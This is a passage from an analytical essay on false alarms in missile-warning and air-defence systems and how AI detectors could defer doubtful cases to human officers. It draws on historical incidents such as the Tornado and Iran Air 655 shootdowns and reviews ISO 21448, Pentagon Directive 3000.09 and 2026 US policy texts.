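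These problems combined in the Tornado case. The Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered many types that Iraq might not have had. The battery received no valid identification signal from the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

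Air-defence radars routinely detect aircraft, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might well not have flagged the Tornado. Deferral would also have seemed risky to the crew, since a real anti-radiation missile could have hit their battery. Narrower criteria for identifying such missiles and a working link to someone who knew which aircraft were returning would both have helped before the crew had to make a decision.

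People can also make a fatal mistake by rejecting a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Telling crews to trust machines less could therefore prevent some accidents but cause others like this one.

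### What a deferral message should contain

In the 2011 instruction, the first voice report on a regional missile attack states whether there have been one or several launches, the nearest country and, when required, the areas at risk. The format has no place for a reason to doubt the report. Hayes also quotes rules for cancelling a false report, which require both a data message and a spoken one, and criticises the instruction's repeated demand for "unambiguous" information as unrealistic.

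A useful deferral message would state four things:

- **The expectation that failed.** "Unfamiliar input" gives an officer almost nothing to check. "Moving too slowly for a missile at this height" points to a particular measurement.
- **What other sensors did not detect.** This has to include whether they were working and covered the area. "No satellite detection" is misleading if no satellite could see the launch area.
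- **Possible harmless causes.** Each should come with a way to test it, such as the moon's current position or a list of planned rocket launches. If no known cause fits, the message should state that too, without implying an attack.
- **The time left.** The officer needs the deadline for a decision as well as the estimated time of impact, along with what will happen if nobody answers.

Applied to two of the historical alarms, the messages might have contained the following.

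| Part of the message | Moon echo, 1960 | Research rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed expectation | The object is climbing far too slowly for a missile | A single missile is flying away from Russia |
| Not detected | No predicted impact; no other site is operating | No launches from American missile fields; submarine areas not covered |
| Harmless causes to check | Moonrise in this direction; interference | Research launch from Andøya |
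| Time left | About 15 minutes if it is a missile | Less than 10 minutes if submarines in the Atlantic are attacking Moscow |

The moon has an entry only if somebody thought of the moon. Without that entry, the officers would still have known from the message what the speed was and that there was no impact prediction, which was enough to doubt the alarm.

The evidence for this design comes from past alarms, and researchers still need to test it on people. An experiment could give officers the same cases with only an alarm, a confidence score or the full message, and measure how many false alarms they accept and how many attacks they dismiss. A longer message could do harm if it takes too long to read. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust. Prompting people to verify an answer independently worked better.

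Each recipient of a deferral needs to acknowledge it. The 2011 procedure requires the reporting unit to call on each recipient and note "Nothing Heard" if there is no reply. Any later cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the original alert. In the Kenwood school case, the principal acted on an alert that safety staff had already cancelled.

### Whether Petrov was an exception

American officials have long regarded people as the essential safeguard. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data, and Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irretrievable action. History gives this view some support, since officers doubted the moon alarm in 1960, the simulated attack in 1979 and the false missiles caused by a faulty chip in 1980. Petrov was therefore one of several people who judged an alarm correctly,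 and Podvig doubts that he was indispensable even in 1983.

Critics reply that these people had favourable conditions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. Sagan also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting faults in the organisation. Bruce Blair argued that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans gained an option to launch missiles while under attack. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

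The number of serious cases is also too small to justify much confidence. Officers avoided disaster in all six threat assessment conferences in NORAD's table for 1977 to 1983. Even with six successes out of six, the true failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The nuclear record is also biased, because a mistake that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. The record for conventional weapons is fuller and includes the shootdowns of the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Flight 655.

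The successes and failures seem to differ more in the evidence people had than in their character. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could consult sensors that the fault had not affected. Petrov had a satellite picture that did not confirm the computer's report. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a machine's classification, no valid identification signal and about a minute to decide. The crew of the Vincennes is a partial exception, since they had correct information and rejected it.

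Armed forces could test this explanation in exercises by giving some officers direct sensor data and others only the system's verdict. The exercises would need to include convincing simulated attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise an officer who dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score. They should also run on computers with no connection to the live warning system, because in November 1979 data from a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays.

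## What standards and military rules require for unspecified inputs

Written rules determine whether anyone has to run such exercises or build a detector that can defer. They don't show whether builders comply or whether the required measures work. The Air Force's 1957 radar requirement named some harmless inputs and, as far as Ray's summary shows, made no provision for any others. The car industry has made the most developed attempt to provide for inputs that a requirement doesn't name.

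### Known and unknown scenarios

An automated car can crash without any part failing, for example if low sun hides a pedestrian from its camera. The false report from Mount Hebo in 1979 was a similar case. ISO's 2022 standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually called ISO 21448, covers such hazards, while a separate standard covers broken parts.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If the standard had covered radar, moonrise at Thule would have started as unknown and hazardous. It would have become known and hazardous after the alarm of October 1960, then known and not hazardous once the Moon Gater was introduced.

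Engineers look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that set off a dangerous reaction, then change the design and test again. One measure in the standard is handing authority back to the driver, which is a form of deferral. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, the carmaker must finally show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

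A low rate of new hazards is much easier to demonstrate for cars than for warning systems. If no new hazard turns up in T hours of driving, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A thousand test cars that each drive ten hours a day cover 3 million hours in 300 days, enough to support a claim of at most one new hazard per million hours. A single radar would need 150 years without a false alarm from an unlisted input to support a claim of at most one every 50 years. Ten radars wouldn't necessarily cut this to 15 years, because the same sun and moon could affect them all.

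A log of past alarms could give a quicker answer. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next alarm has a cause nobody has seen before at roughly

P(new cause) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of alarms that people have investigated and N₁ is the number of causes that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 alarms include 20 causes that occurred once each, about 2 per cent of future alarms should have a new cause. NORAD's unpublished records of its display conferences might allow such an estimate. The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the past, and satellites broke that assumption within a few years of the 1957 requirement.

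ISO 21448 doesn't apply to radars or satellites. Its rules for cars may change, since the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was under review in 2026.

### Leaving the operational design domain

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers say it can run safely, such as certain roads and a maximum amount of rain. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety guarantees don't hold outside those conditions, so the car needs a way to detect that it has left them. It can then hand control to a driver or pull over and stop.

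A missile-warning radar can't pull over as a self-driving car can, and nobody can choose what crosses the sky. Hodge and colleagues note that a car able to drive itself anywhere would have an operating domain as large as the real world. A missile-warning system is in nearly the same position. Switching it off would also be dangerous if commanders in a crisis treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. The safest fallback is probably to keep reporting, mark the reports as doubtful and send the raw data with them.

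Checking the domain would catch only some of the historical inputs. Designers could have set an upper limit on background radio noise, which the solar burst of 1967 would have exceeded. The radar could then have reported that it was outside its tested conditions without identifying the source as the sun or a jammer. Moonrise would not have exceeded any limit on weather or noise. In Hodge and colleagues' scheme, it was inside the domain but outside the model, so only a check on the echoes could have flagged it.

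### What a detector adds to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues find that OOD detectors can help at most stages of building one. Before training, a detector can help engineers find gaps and wrong labels in the data. In service, it can show that the world no longer matches the safety case's assumptions, so engineers know to revise the case.

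They also want measurable requirements. A specification should state the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector must catch and the share of familiar ones it may wrongly flag, rather than just require "a robust OOD detector".

This is sensible, but the catch rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose, as the experiments with photographs showed. A contractor who chose the test collection could therefore meet almost any target. A safety case should state who chose the unfamiliar inputs and whether the developers had seen them.

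Hodge and colleagues also note that a detector built into the model is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model's. A separate detector is more independent, but it often suits only one model. The paper cites a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data reduced performance by amounts that were hard to predict.

They also observe that most of the data-checking techniques they describe ignore the order of events in time. This is a serious omission for a warning system, because the best clue that the moon was not a missile was how slowly it rose.

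### Directive 3000.09

The nearest American military equivalent is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to a missile-warning satellite. It covers a missile battery, including the functions that find, track and identify the battery's targets.

Several of the directive's provisions come close to addressing unlisted inputs. It lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to keep the probability and consequences of failures low. Testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which means surprising behaviour by the system. Testers might provoke it with strange inputs, but the directive doesn't require this.

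Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Both requirements help after an unfamiliar input has appeared, much as RCA's engineers fixed the moon problem after the alarm.

The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request the operator's input before continuing if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This deferral rule would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because a confident misclassification doesn't by itself trigger it. The Patriot system had misclassified the jet, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the system exceeded a limit on time or place.

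Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment such as missiles and aircraft. They still have to meet the rules on design and testing. The exemption is reasonable because people on a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, but it covers the crews with the least time to question an odd input.

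One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested "within those defined uses". This may even narrow the tests. ISO 21448 goes further by requiring evidence about scenarios that the engineers have not identified.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version by early December.

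The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt, not just weapons, to be "robust". It defines this as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The requirement would apply to a missile-warning system, and it is the clearest reference to unspecified inputs in any of the American texts.

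But the memorandum doesn't state what level of performance is enough. A contractor could take the definition to mean that the system should keep giving verdicts in strange conditions, when it would often be safer to withhold them. The memorandum also requires "controllability", the ability to monitor and correct a system, which fits deferral better. Officials had until early October to submit standard test methods for review, and those methods could settle whether a system should defer in such conditions.

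The definition of a weapon may change as well. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive's testing rules would cover more of the software that processes sensor data, but probably not software that only warns of missiles.

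The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would require ways for people to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would not require systems to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

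The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for unlisted inputs, because engineers need a record of past causes of failure to estimate how often new ones appear. However, the Pentagon office that would check whether the systems work as expected faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by Congress's audit agency in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition systems.

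### Human judgement in allied rules

Allied rules rely mostly on the person in charge. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A British military publication of November 2024 uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase requires a system to alert the person when an input is outside its specification. NATO's principles also provide for testing but, like the Pentagon's, only within well-defined uses.

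"Appropriate" is also hard to enforce. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide can't exercise the same judgement as a headquarters with an hour. But a designer can't tell from the phrase whether a deferral message is compulsory.

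### Commitments on nuclear use

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a missile warning informs such a decision.

Later texts are mostly narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover warnings of an attack. An American defence act passed the next month protects the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

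The June 2026 memorandum may also have removed an American safeguard. It cancelled a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which very likely includes a framework issued with the 2024 memorandum. That framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to informing or executing a presidential nuclear decision. Other rules, some of them secret, may contain the same ban.

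All these texts concern who acts or decides, so an officer who reads an AI system's mistaken report and passes it on would satisfy even the 2022 promise.

### Fail-safe reviews and the misleading warning

A nuclear fail-safe review is a broad, independent check on whether accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised action could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in a defence act of December 2021. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed country conduct such reviews periodically and extend them to AI.

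She argues that neither side can do this alone, because the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A joint review would first have to find out where AI is already in use.

Williams also objects to relying on a person to make the final decision. She writes that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. Agahi illustrates the danger of unverified intelligence with the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

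The objection is sound, and it would hold even without automation bias. An officer can treat two cases differently only if he can see a difference between them. If an AI system reports "missile, 99 per cent" for both a moonrise and a real launch, an officer who has only that report must accept both or reject both, however careful or sceptical he is. Petrov had information beyond the computer's verdict.

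Rules that require only a human decision don't guarantee that officers will have other evidence or that leaders can wait. Defenders of human control can reply that officers usually do and that leaders can, as in June 1980. A rule could also require that officers have direct access to the separate sensors and that the system report any failed check along with its verdict.

Reviewers could test this with recordings of past false alarms, simulated attacks and harmless inputs that the developers had never seen. They would need to follow each case from the sensor to the last officer who handles it and note where any doubt stopped being passed on. The review still couldn't include causes that no reviewer had thought of, and governments would probably keep the results secret.

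Software is also updated more often than review panels meet. If a country reviewed its systems every five years and its contractors updated the software every month, 59 of every 60 versions would enter service without a review. The reviewers would have to leave their test cases under the control of someone other than the contractor, so that officials could run them before each update.
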